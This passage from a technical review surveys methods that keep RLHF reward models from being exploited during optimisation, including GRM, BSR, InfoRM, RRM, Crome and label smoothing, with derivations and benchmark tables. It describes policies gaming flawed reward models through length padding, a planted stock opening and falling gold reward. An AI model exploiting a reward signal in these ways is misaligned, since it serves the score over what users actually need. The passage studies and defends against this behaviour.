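J is the usual KL-penalised objective, with reference model π₀ and penalty weight τ, and γ sets how much the adversary matters. The policy that maximises J has the same form as in the five-output example:

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the average of exp(r/τ) over the reference model's responses, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. With this policy, J equals the average of τ log Z(x) over the prompts. Because of the exponential, a few very high scores can make Z(x) large even if the reference model rarely gives the responses that receive them. Making Z(x) small therefore discourages the kind of error that optimisation exploits.

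There is a loophole, though. Subtracting the same constant from every score reduces Z as much as one likes without changing any preference. Yang and colleagues close it by requiring the scores to average zero over the responses of some fixed policy, which they call the calibration policy. Rearranging the formula for π\* gives

r(x, y) = τ log(π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + τ log Z(x).

Averaged over the calibration policy's responses, the left side is zero, so

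average τ log Z(x) = −τ · average log(π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

Reducing the adversary's payoff now means making π\* assign high probability to the calibration responses. If these are the chosen responses in the preference data, the term becomes the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, −log π\*(y⁺ | x), except for a component that depends only on the reference model.

Substituting the same expression for r into the reward loss gives a second text-generation loss. Z cancels because both responses in a pair have the same prompt, leaving the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model. At this stage the DPO term is only the reward loss written another way, and only the supervised term comes from the adversary.

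The next step in the derivation is less rigorous. Computing π\* is impractical because it requires Z(x), a sum over every possible response, so Yang and colleagues replace π\* with the language-model head. They train this head separately, and only the shared hidden states link it to the reward head. The language-model head therefore need not represent the policy that would best exploit the reward. No adversary generates responses during training, and a very high score on a strange response adds nothing to the loss. This means GRM is not adversarial training in the usual sense, and the case for it depends on experimental results.

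One of these experiments suggests that preserving features explains GRM's benefit better than the adversarial argument does. Yang and colleagues replaced the preference responses in the text-generation loss with ordinary pretraining text, such as web pages and books, although the derivation gives no reason to use it. With 400,000 preference pairs, this version scored 79.2% on HHH-Alignment, close to GRM's 79.8%. With 40,000 pairs, it scored 74.5%, compared with 78.7% for GRM and 70.3% for ordinary training. General text therefore provides much of the benefit, and text resembling the preference data adds more when pairs are scarce.

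### Three versions of the extra loss

Yang and colleagues tested three text-generation losses. In the formulas below, p is the probability the language-model head assigns to a response, and p₀ is the probability the original model assigns to it.

- DPO: −log σ(0.1 · [log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))])
- DPO without a reference model: −log σ(0.1 · [log p(y⁺) − log p(y⁻)])
- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT): −log σ(0.1 · log p(y⁺))

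The DPO version requires a second copy of the original model in memory. The SFT version uses the fewest resources because it needs only the chosen responses. Its unusual-looking formula is almost exactly a tenth of the standard loss for a response of ordinary length, because the log-probability of such a response is a large negative number. Consistent with this, the standard loss worked about equally well when its weight was ten times smaller.

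The main experiments used Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference pairs, and two base models, Gemma with 2 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion. These are the accuracies in per cent for the Gemma reward models:

| Training method | Held-out, 40K pairs | HHH, 40K | MT-Bench, 40K | Held-out, 400K pairs | HHH, 400K | MT-Bench, 400K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward head only | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
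| Ordinary | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Label smoothing | 68.5 | 68.8 | 71.9 | 71.5 | 72.1 | 71.2 |
| Margin | 69.6 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 72.0 | 75.0 | 72.6 |
| Ensemble of three | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| GRM, DPO | 70.2 | 71.6 | 71.3 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 73.4 |
| GRM, DPO without reference | 71.4 | 76.6 | 72.1 | 73.9 | 79.7 | 73.0 |
| GRM, SFT | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

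With 400,000 training pairs, GRM with the SFT loss gains 6.4 points on HHH-Alignment but only 1.1 on held-out pairs. This difference would be expected if the method mainly protects features that the training pairs do not test. The gain on MT-Bench is 2.2 points, so the benefit varies considerably between transfer tests.

The method also makes better use of scarce data. On both transfer tests, GRM trained on 40,000 pairs beats ordinary training on 400,000. The choice of text-generation loss matters more when data is scarce. With 40,000 pairs, the DPO version gains 1.3 points on HHH-Alignment, while the SFT version gains 8.4. Yang and colleagues made SFT their default.

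RewardBench gives a less uniform picture. Yang and colleagues tried GRM with its default reward head, which has two layers, and with a single linear layer. An ensemble, which averages the scores of three separately trained reward models, matched or beat at least one of these versions in the following cases:

| Base model and training pairs | RewardBench category | Ensemble | GRM, two-layer head | GRM, linear head |
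|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400K | Average | 71.0 | 70.8 | 71.5 |
| Gemma 2B, 400K | Chat | 98.0 | 97.8 | 96.1 |
| Gemma 2B, 400K | Reasoning | 71.3 | 65.2 | 69.3 |
| Gemma 2B, 40K | Chat | 96.1 | 94.1 | 94.7 |
| Gemma 2B, 40K | Reasoning | 67.6 | 61.5 | 77.0 |
| Mistral 7B, 400K | Reasoning | 73.0 | 71.2 | 79.2 |

The reasoning scores depend heavily on the reward head. With the Mistral model and 40,000 pairs, both versions of GRM beat the ensemble in every category, averaging about 78% against the ensemble's 69.3%. In a larger test, Yang and colleagues trained all the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. GRM averaged 87.0% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for an existing reward model with the same base and training data. Most of that gain came from reasoning.

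Reward models can still miss some flaws when their hidden states are preserved. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, a later reward model from the same family, usually failed to detect missing caveats in RewardHackBench.

### Results when a policy optimises the score

The accuracy results are for fixed responses. To test GRM under optimisation, Yang and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' gold-and-proxy design. They labelled 20,000 pairs with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, trained proxies on these pairs, and then optimised a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy against each proxy.

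The best-of-n experiments went up to n = 405, a KL divergence of 5 nats. Beyond about 4 nats, gold reward levelled off or fell for some of the other proxies but kept rising for GRM. With 7-billion-parameter proxies, GRM reached a gold reward of about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for ordinary training. Gao and colleagues went much further than 5 nats, so GRM's gold reward could still peak at a higher KL divergence.

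The methods differed more sharply under PPO. With the other reward models, gold reward soon began to fall while proxy scores rose, whereas with GRM both rose. The paper introduces PPO with a KL penalty, but its appendix lists the penalty's weight as 0.0. The runs are therefore a demanding test of the reward model itself, but they do not show how much GRM would help a developer who already uses a KL penalty.

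When a user asked how to get a simple kite into the air, the policy trained with the ordinary reward model summarised the conversation and suggested further research, while the GRM policy gave instructions. GPT-4o compared the two policies on 100 prompts. With 2-billion-parameter reward models, it preferred the GRM policy on 68 prompts and the other on 27. With 7-billion-parameter reward models, the counts were 73 and 21. However, the policy trained with the ordinary reward model had completed a full run of unpenalised PPO, so stopping it earlier might have narrowed the gap.

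Yang and colleagues also swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random 25% of the training pairs. This made over-optimisation worse for most of the other reward models, but GRM still reached a peak gold reward above 1.0 in both best-of-n and PPO, without a significant decline afterwards. Random swaps are fairly mild errors because they favour no particular feature, whereas annotators who consistently preferred long answers would bias a reward model towards longer answers.

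The choice of gold model limits all these results. Yang and colleagues used a Mistral reward model fitted to the whole of Unified-Feedback, which also supplied the prompts and responses for the proxies. If the labels in that dataset favour longer responses, the gold model probably does too, and a policy that exploited this preference would appear to improve. Yang and colleagues also tested no reward model above 10 billion parameters. Larger models may benefit less from regularisation, since their hidden states tend to be better and ordinary reward training tends to work better on them.

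### Keeping scores centred

GRM regularises the hidden states through a second task. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) regularises the scores instead, based on a different explanation of what goes wrong in the hidden states.

The Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between two scores widens, so training always pushes the gap wider. Because the score is w · h, training can do this by increasing the norm (length) of h, which makes the scores more extreme without separating good responses from bad ones any better. Hong and colleagues argue that the norms come to vary too much between responses, and that this is the main cause of poor performance on unfamiliar inputs.

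They add a penalty called batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR):

loss = Bradley–Terry loss + λ · (average score in the batch)².

A batch is the group of pairs used for one training step, here 128. Hong and colleagues describe BSR as a penalty on scores of abnormally large magnitude, but its formula does this only indirectly. Within a batch, the penalty pushes every score in the same direction by the same amount, and scores of 10 and −10 cancel out completely. The effect on spread appears only over many batches. For random batches of N pairs, the expected penalty is

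λ · (M² + V/N),

where M is the mean score over all the data and V is the variance of the pairs' average scores. BSR therefore centres the scores firmly at zero but presses only weakly against differences between pairs. It does not directly limit the gap within a pair, which the reward model needs in order to express a preference.

Hong and colleagues trained reward models with and without BSR on pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses from 17 language models, with an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold standard. The four tests used responses from either the same language models or four others, and prompts that were either used in training or new. For three of the tests, Hong and colleagues reported Kendall's rank correlation K, which the table below converts into the share of pairs ranked correctly, (1 + K)/2. Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent without and then with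 BSR.

| Reward model | Familiar prompts and response models | New prompts | New response models | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 81.3 → 81.3 | 80.8 → 81.0 | 75.6 → 76.2 | 75.3 → 76.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 84.2 → 84.2 | 84.2 → 84.2 | 78.0 → 78.1 | 77.8 → 77.9 |
| Llama 3B | 84.8 → 84.9 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 81.0 → 82.0 | 80.5 → 81.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 85.0 → 85.4 | 85.3 → 86.0 | 79.6 → 80.0 | 79.4 → 80.5 |

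BSR helps most where the responses or prompts are unfamiliar, as intended, but the gains never exceed about 1.2 points. Changing the source of the responses affects accuracy much more than BSR does. For the Qwen 3B model on new prompts, accuracy falls when the responses also come from new models, by 5.9 points without BSR and 5.5 points with it.

The comparison also included a loss that removes differences in norm altogether, which did worse than ordinary training in every test. Norms therefore seem to carry some useful information about quality, which favours a gentle penalty over a strict limit.

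Hong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each sampled response's reward with the rewards of other samples for the same prompt. Training ran for five epochs, or passes over the prompts, with a KL penalty of weight 0.05. Gold reward kept rising with the BSR reward model, but levelled off in the second half of training with the ordinary one. This supports the method, although a plateau is less severe than a fall, and the KL penalty also helped limit over-optimisation in both runs.

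They then applied BSR to an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model and tested it on RM-Bench. In the benchmark's hard pairs, the worse response has the more attractive style, and in its easy pairs, the better response does. At the largest penalty, λ = 0.01, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 55.7% on hard pairs and fell from 88.4% to 81.9% on easy pairs, while the overall score stayed at about 70%. The regularised reward model apparently relied less on style without becoming more accurate overall. Relying less on style could still reduce over-optimisation, because a policy can easily exaggerate style. The comparison is not fully controlled, because the unregularised model was another team's published checkpoint.

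Hong and colleagues chose λ = 0.001 to train a final policy, which they tested on AlpacaEval 2.0. In this benchmark GPT-4 judges the responses, with a correction for length. The policy's win rate was 9.02%, against 8.41% with the ordinary reward model. The paper's abstract reports this difference of 0.6 percentage points as a 7% increase, which is the relative change. More strikingly, the policy's responses were 39% shorter than with the ordinary reward model.

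### A similar penalty that did not help

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, found no benefit from a related penalty. They studied multimodal reward models, which judge responses to images as well as text, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and about 200,000 preference pairs. Their penalty was

λ · average of (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))².

Benchmark scores generally fell as λ increased from 0 to 0.1, so the final model omits the penalty. Dividing each response's score by the logarithm of its length, to counter a preference for long answers, did not help either.

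The two penalties look alike but can behave differently. Suppose one prompt has two good responses, with scores of 5 and 3, and another has two poor ones, with scores of −3 and −5. The four scores average zero, so BSR adds no penalty. The penalty in *BaseReward* squares each pair's sum before averaging, which gives 64λ. It therefore pushes every pair towards the same centre, even if one prompt's responses are much better than the other's. At the same λ and with 128 pairs in a batch, it pushes against differences between pairs more than a hundred times as hard as BSR does. Zhang and colleagues also tried much larger values of λ than the 0.001 that Hong and colleagues mostly used.

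Their result is therefore more a warning about strong centring within pairs than a failed replication of BSR. It also doesn't settle how the penalties affect over-optimisation, because they compared the penalties only on fixed benchmarks. One of those benchmarks comes from the same project as part of the training data, and regularisation can reduce accuracy on familiar pairs while improving it elsewhere.

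Replacing a linear reward head with a suitable two-layer head was simpler and had a larger effect in their experiments, raising accuracy on one multimodal benchmark from 71.2% to 76.5%. For GRM, however, the linear head usually gave the better RewardBench average, so the best head seems to depend on the setting.

### Softening the labels

The urge to widen score gaps for ever comes from treating each preference label as certain. Label smoothing replaces this certainty with a fixed doubt ε. If Δ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, the loss becomes

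−(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ).

The label-smoothed loss is lowest when the predicted probability that the preferred response is better equals 1 − ε. For ε = 0.1, this happens when the two responses' scores differ by log 9, or about 2.2 points, and a wider gap raises the loss. Label smoothing uses the same ε for every pair, whether the better response is obvious or the annotators could barely choose between the two.

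In Yang and colleagues' experiments, label smoothing did not consistently improve accuracy, and with 7-billion-parameter reward models, gold reward fell rapidly under both best-of-n and PPO. But the label-smoothing formula in their appendix has −log σ(Δ) in both terms, with opposite signs, so it reduces to (1 − 2ε) times the ordinary loss. For ε = 0.1, this only multiplies the loss by 0.8 and does not limit the score gap Δ. The code may have used the correct formula. If it used the printed one, the experiment did not test label smoothing, and the differences from ordinary training, which reach several points on RewardBench, would be mostly random variation between runs.

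A margin loss uses extra information about how much better the chosen response is:

−log σ(Δ − m).

The margin m is larger for clearer preferences, so training pushes the scores of those responses further apart. With a gap of 2, the loss is 0.13 without a margin and 0.31 with a margin of 1. Unlike label smoothing, which limits all gaps, a margin loss widens some of them in proportion to the strength of the preference, which a simple choice between two responses doesn't record. Yang and colleagues took their margins from the ratings in Unified-Feedback. Adding the margin raised the Gemma reward model's score on HHH-Alignment by 1.6 points with 400,000 pairs, but lowered the Mistral model's score on RewardBench by 5.4 points with 40,000 pairs. Margins made best-of-n somewhat more robust but did not prevent the decline under PPO.

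*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) softens each label by a different amount. In its opening example of how hard labels fail, three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of the first response with the second, but only one of the first with the third. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the third response wins that single comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, the loss keeps falling as the third response's score rises, so full training pushes this score towards infinity. A policy that maximises the learned reward will then always choose the third response, even though its true reward is 0.

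A standard remedy is pessimism, which scores uncertain responses low, for example by subtracting a margin of error from each estimate. Subtracting a finite amount does not help if the estimate has diverged to infinity. Stopping training early works better. If all scores start equal, one small training step makes each response's score proportional to its wins minus its losses. That difference would be about +460 for the first response and at most +1 for the third, so the first would rank above the third. Zhu and colleagues offer this as a reason developers usually train reward models for only one or two epochs.

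Their method allows longer training by updating the labels along with the model. If y is the current label for a comparison between responses a and b, starting at 1 when a won and 0 when b won, then after each epoch

new y = (1 − η) · y + η · σ(r(a) − r(b)).

The outcome depends on whether the scores or the labels change faster. When the data contain many comparisons of two responses, the gap between their scores quickly settles near the true difference, before the labels change much. When a comparison is rare, its label drifts towards one half before it has much effect on the scores. In the example, the first response ends near 0.5, the second near −0.5 and the third near its starting score of 0, so the policy chooses correctly.

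The method still needs a stopping rule. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for a single pair of responses, the process has only one stationary point, where the scores are equal and the label is one half. Enough training would therefore erase even well-supported preferences. In practice, the researchers stop at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.

The experiments used human-written prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, a 6-billion-parameter gold model, and proxies of 125 million to 3 billion parameters. With ordinary training, the proxies began to overfit after one or two epochs, and a 125-million-parameter policy over-optimised them within a few thousand PPO steps. With softened labels, the test loss fell and then levelled off, and gold reward continued to rise. These are small models, and the theory fits language less well than it fits the three-response example. Because most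 real responses appear in only one or two comparisons, what counts as rare depends on how the reward model groups similar texts.

Zhu and colleagues attribute over-optimisation to random variation in the preference data, and note that bias may contribute too. Their method does not correct a bias that most pairs share. In the earlier example of facts and padding, all the labels are right, and softening them would shrink the score gaps without changing how much of the score comes from facts rather than length.

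## Teaching the reward model to ignore irrelevant features

Regularisation applies to a reward model's hidden states or scores as a whole, while other reward-side methods target spurious features. A developer can compress the hidden state until it holds little beyond what predicts preference, add training pairs in which a spurious feature no longer accompanies the better response, or isolate the feature inside the reward model and discard it. All three methods require the developer to know something in advance about what is irrelevant, but the knowledge required differs between them.

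### Compressing the hidden state

An information bottleneck is a narrow internal representation that has to carry everything a model uses for its prediction. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, put one between a reward model's hidden state and its score. Let X be the text, S the compressed representation and Y the preference label. The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. InfoRM tries to maximise

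I(S; Y) − κ · I(X; S | Y).

The first term is large if S predicts the label well. The second is the information that S holds about the text beyond what the label accounts for, and κ sets how heavily it is penalised. Nobody can compute these quantities directly for text, so Miao, Zhang and colleagues derive a trainable loss in four steps.

1. They replace I(X; S | Y) with I(X; S). Because S comes from X alone, I(X; S) = I(X; S | Y) + I(S; Y), so the new penalty is at least as large as the old one. It also charges for information that does predict preference.
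2. They bound I(X; S) from above by the average KL divergence between the distribution of S for a given text and a standard normal distribution. If S had that same distribution for every text, it would reveal nothing about any of them.
3. They make the distribution of S normal as well. For each response, the network outputs a mean m and a spread v in each of K dimensions, and training uses the noisy value s = m + v · ε, where ε is standard normal noise. The KL divergence is then ½ · (m² + v² − 1 − log v²), summed over the dimensions.
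4. A small network g turns s into a score, and the Bradley–Terry loss takes the place of the first term.

For one preference pair, the result is

loss = −log σ(g(s⁺) − g(s⁻)) + κ · (KL⁺ + KL⁻).

The penalty is zero for a dimension with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which carries no information. A dimension with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 has a penalty of 2.3 nats, which adds 0.23 to the loss when κ is 0.1. Training keeps such a dimension only if it reduces the preference prediction loss by more than that. Miao, Zhang and colleagues tried between 32 and 128 dimensions, and values of κ from 0.001 to 0.1.

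InfoRM needs no list of spurious features, but it relies on the labels being predictable without them. In the earlier data set, every answer uses 40 words per fact, so the word count is always proportional to the fact count. A dimension that encodes either count incurs the same compression penalty and predicts the labels equally well, so compression does not favour the fact count. It can only remove features that do not help predict the labels or that duplicate other features. If annotators prefer longer answers for their length alone, length helps predict their labels, so the training objective favours keeping it.

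Miao, Zhang and colleagues quote a bound on the reward model's error, but it does not close this gap. Under the bound, error on new data stays closer to training error when S carries less information. The bound applies only when the new data come from the same distribution as the training data, and optimisation produces responses from a different one.

InfoRM did better in experiments than we would expect from this argument. With a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 1.4 billion parameters, gold reward fell late in PPO training with an ordinary proxy but kept rising with InfoRM, even when the researchers flipped 25% of the labels. On real preference data, held-out accuracy for helpfulness hardly changed, from 73.6% to 73.7%. Accuracy on unfamiliar data rose from 65.4% to 66.6% on AlpacaEval and from 40.6% to 46.9% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.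 Policies trained with InfoRM also wrote markedly shorter responses on about a dozen data sets, so compression does seem to weaken the preference for length.

GPT-4 compared the resulting policies on questions about helpfulness. The InfoRM policy won 54.5% of comparisons with the ordinary reward model's policy and lost 12.0%. It won 43.1% and lost 23.8% against an ensemble, and won 41.1% and lost 25.5% against WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models to make one. Miao, Zhang and colleagues tried several training settings for the ordinary reward model and WARM, and reported the ones that did best against InfoRM. InfoRM and WARM were nearly level on AlpacaFarm, a set of more general instructions, where InfoRM won 30.3% of comparisons and lost 29.2%.

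Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, repeated the comparison with four base models. Each cell gives the percentages of helpfulness comparisons that InfoRM won and lost, and the rest were ties.

| Opponent | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 58.5 / 13.9 | 75.5 / 8.6 | 71.1 / 13.4 | 40.5 / 20.1 |
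| Ensemble, average score | 49.2 / 15.3 | 40.3 / 20.2 | 34.8 / 22.0 | 37.3 / 21.3 |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 44.0 / 17.7 | 55.5 / 16.0 | 46.2 / 17.6 | 36.1 / 21.6 |
| Ensemble, average less a penalty for disagreement | 48.7 / 15.6 | 49.7 / 19.6 | 44.9 / 19.6 | 37.5 / 20.4 |
| WARM | 61.1 / 12.3 | 59.8 / 14.9 | 58.2 / 15.1 | 46.8 / 19.7 |

InfoRM came out ahead in every cell, and it needs only one reward model where an ensemble needs several. The top row flatters it somewhat, because the ordinary reward model's policy trained without a KL penalty and was free to over-optimise. (The same paper also uses the compressed representation to penalise the policy directly, which is a policy-side defence.)

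### One preference pair, altered in three ways

More varied data might separate quality from length when a data set cannot. Three methods generate such data by rewriting or recombining existing responses. A RewardBench pair that Wu and colleagues use as an example shows how the methods differ. The prompt is "Name two animal species that live in the ocean." The chosen response is "Dolphin and shark." The rejected response, which names three animals, is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins."

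The table lists training examples that each method could make from this pair. The texts about France, camels and roses are invented for illustration.

| Method | Prompt | First response | Second response | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | Two ocean species | Dolphin and shark. | The capital of France is Lyon. | First is better |
| RRM | Two ocean species | Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins. | Paris. | First is better |
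| RRM | Two ocean species | Paris. | The capital of France is Lyon. | Tie |
| Crome | Two ocean species | Dolphin and shark. | Dolphin and camel. | First is better |
| Crome | Two ocean species | Common ocean animals include sharks and dolphins. | Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins. | First is better |
| Crome | How to prune a rose | Dolphin and shark. | Dolphin and camel. | Tie |
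| Paraphrase penalty | Two ocean species | Dolphin and shark. | Shark and dolphin. | Same score |

### RRM: borrowing responses from other prompts

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong et al., 2024) starts from a causal diagram, which maps causes to their effects. The prompt and the two responses together determine a contextual signal, which is how much better one response serves that prompt. The responses alone determine an artifact, such as a difference in length or formatting. The contextual signal affects the preference label, and the reward model should learn that the artifact does not.

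Ordinary preference data is not always enough to determine whether that second arrow exists. Liu, Xiong and colleagues prove this with a case in which signal and artifact are perfectly correlated, as facts and words are in the 40-word example. Also, both responses in an ordinary pair suit the prompt, so a reward model can do well on such pairs while largely ignoring the prompt.

RRM (robust reward model) therefore shuffles the data set twice to give each prompt four responses written for two other prompts. Pairing each of the prompt's own two responses with each of these four gives eight new pairs, in which the prompt's own response always wins. Pairing the four with each other gives six more, all labelled as ties. In the eight pairs with a winner, originally chosen and originally rejected responses win equally often and lose equally often, so length and formatting no longer indicate the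 winner.

RRM needs no list of artifacts and no further human labelling. It assumes that artifacts do not depend on the prompt, and that even a rejected response suits its own prompt better than a response taken from another prompt does.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues conclude that training on the added pairs removes the arrow from artifact to label. That conclusion is too strong, because the original pairs stay in the data. For example, a reward model could give off-topic responses zero and on-topic responses a score equal to their length. It would rank every added pair correctly and score every added tie equally, but still favour padding in on-topic responses. Whether real training produces such a rule or a better one is an empirical question.

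They first trained an ordinary reward model on the original 700,000 preference pairs. They then ran it on half of the new examples and kept those where its predicted probability was at least 0.2 from the target, which brought the training set to 2.4 million. About 60% of the chosen responses in the original data were longer than the rejected ones, but in the new data the chosen responses were slightly shorter on average.

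Both reward models used the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and took both responses as input together. RRM raised the average RewardBench score from 80.6% to 84.2%. The score on hard chat pairs rose most, from 51.5% to 65.6%, while the reasoning score fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu, Xiong and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and code, which would explain why reasoning didn't improve but not why it fell by four points.

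Each reward model then selected responses, either directly by best-of-n or by labelling pairs for DPO training. AlpacaEval 2.0 compared the results with GPT-4's responses:

| Reward model | Policy | Win rate corrected for length | Plain win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Best of 8 | 36.9% | 50.1% | 3,072 |
| RRM | Best of 8 | 47.7% | 53.2% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary | Best of 64 | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 |
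| RRM | Best of 64 | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary | DPO | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| RRM | DPO | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |

Much of the gain is in shorter responses, since the DPO policy's plain win rate rose by only two points while its responses became almost 30% shorter. Going from 8 to 64 samples raised RRM's corrected win rate by 15 points and the ordinary reward model's by fewer than 4, so RRM made better use of extra optimisation over this range. Leaving out the ties lowered the DPO policy's win rate by less than a point and slightly raised its MT-Bench score.

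In a more direct test, the team added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of a tenth of the chosen responses in the training data. They added the same words at random to between 5% and 50% of candidate responses, and had each reward model pick the best of 8 or 64. The ordinary reward model picked responses with the planted opening more often than RRM did. However, the opening has nothing to do with any prompt, so it is exactly the kind of artifact that borrowing responses should remove.

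### Crome: changing one quality at a time

Responses borrowed from other prompts usually differ from a prompt's own responses in every respect, including topic. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) wanted pairs that differ in one aspect of quality, and they present their method, Crome, in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes RRM as weakening the influence of spurious attributes and Crome as strengthening the influence of intended ones.

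Crome uses a language model to identify the attributes that make a response to the prompt good, such as accuracy or relevance. The same model then rewrites responses to make one attribute worse or better, changing as little else as possible. The reward model should rank a degraded version below the original and an upgraded version above it. For example, the degraded response "Dolphin and camel." has the same length and form as the chosen response, so a reward model can rank the two correctly only by checking the animals.

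Some rewrites change more than they should. Cutting the whales from the rejected response makes it follow the instruction, but also makes it shorter, and adding a missing explanation would make a response longer. Crome therefore places pairs of responses, both original and rewritten, under an unrelated prompt and labels them as ties. Under a question about roses, neither the extra animal nor the extra word should earn anything. For a tie with a score difference of Δ, the loss is

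−½ · (log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)).

The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. This method has the same loophole as RRM, because a reward model could ignore length when the prompt is unrelated to the response and still reward it elsewhere.

Crome requires identifying the attributes of real quality, but not the spurious ones. This is attractive because there are far more spurious attributes than real ones. In a simplified setting, Srivastava and colleagues show that the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes. The result assumes ideal rewrites and that changing a real attribute never changes a spurious one. The whale example breaks the second assumption, as would most rewrites that add information.

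The ordinary, RRM and Crome reward models were trained on UltraFeedback, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the rewriting model. "Side by side" models read both responses at once, and "separate" models score each response alone. The figures are average RewardBench accuracy in per cent.

| Base model | Scoring | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Side by side | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
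| Gemma 2 9B | Separate | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Side by side | 78.2 | 82.0 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Separate | 72.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Side by side | 53.8 | 66.2 | 70.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Separate | 65.5 | 67.0 | 72.5 |

Most of Crome's lead over RRM comes from safety, where it scores 6 to 12 points higher. On hard chat pairs, RRM scores higher in three of the six settings. Crome also did better than the other two on 21 of the 23 reWordBench wording changes that the team reproduced, none of which it had trained on.

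Some of the improvement may come from the rewriting model's judgement, which RRM does not use. When the smaller Gemma 3 27B did the rewriting, the side-by-side Gemma 9B model scored 85.2%, and its lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as evidence that the causal design matters beyond the rewriting model's knowledge. That may be right, but even the smaller rewriting model is three times the size of the reward model it helps to train, so its knowledge could also explain the remaining lead.

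In best-of-n sampling with n = 4, GPT-4 preferred the response picked by Crome in 28.0% of comparisons and the one picked by RRM in 14.1%. With n = 32, the figures were 45.5% and 22.0%. The margin widens only because there are fewer ties, probably because the two reward models pick the same response less often from a larger set. At both values of n, Crome wins about two-thirds of the comparisons that aren't ties. Its advantage therefore holds up to n = 32, but that is a KL divergence of only 2.5 nats, and these results don't show how Crome would perform under much stronger optimisation.

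### Penalising different scores for paraphrases

Wu and colleagues use a simpler form of the same idea. Their reward model learns from human ratings instead of preference pairs. For a response y with rating q and a machine-written paraphrase y′, the loss is

(r(x, y) − q)² + 10 · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))².

Suppose that "Dolphin and shark." has a rating of 4, and that the reward model gives it 3.9 but gives "Shark and dolphin." 3.2. The first term is 0.01 and the second is 4.9, so nearly all the pressure is to bring the two scores together. Simply adding the paraphrase to the training data with the same rating would give a loss of only 0.65. Wu and colleagues tested that alternative too:

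| Category | Ordinary: before → after changes | Added paraphrases | Paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 93.0 → 80.8 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Chat, hard pairs | 70.6 → 54.1 | 67.5 → 54.6 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 79.8 → 72.6 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 85.2 → 67.0 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

The penalty lowers scores on the original benchmark by 2 to 6 points and raises them on the altered versions by 3 to 4 points, except in safety, where scores fall on both the original and the altered versions. Wu and colleagues attribute the safety result to the lack of safety examples in their training data.

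Although the penalty is trained on paraphrases, it helps less consistently with them than with other changes. The loss from paraphrasing fell from 5.0 to 1.4 points in chat, but rose slightly in reasoning, from 4.9 to 5.5. The loss from all other changes fell in every category. Training on paraphrases thus seems to make the reward model steadier in general, not just against rewording. Wu and colleagues also had each reward model pick the best of 64 responses, which served either as the final output or as data for fine-tuning the policy. Judged by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the results from the penalised model were consistently better than those from the ordinary one, winning up to 59% of comparisons.

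The developer must know which rewrites preserve quality. Srivastava and colleagues tried paraphrases as another source of ties, and they warn that a rewrite can change the content by accident. Paraphrasing also preserves any feature that the paraphraser isn't told to change. If a paraphrase replaces padding with equally long padding, the penalty doesn't train the reward model to stop favouring length.

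### Separate heads for length and quality

Some methods act on the reward model's internal features. *ODIN* (2024) attaches two linear heads to the same hidden state and trains the sum of their scores to fit the preference labels. Extra terms in the loss push one head's score to correlate with response length and the other's not to. The first head learns the part of the preferences that length predicts, and the developer discards it before training the policy on the other head's score.

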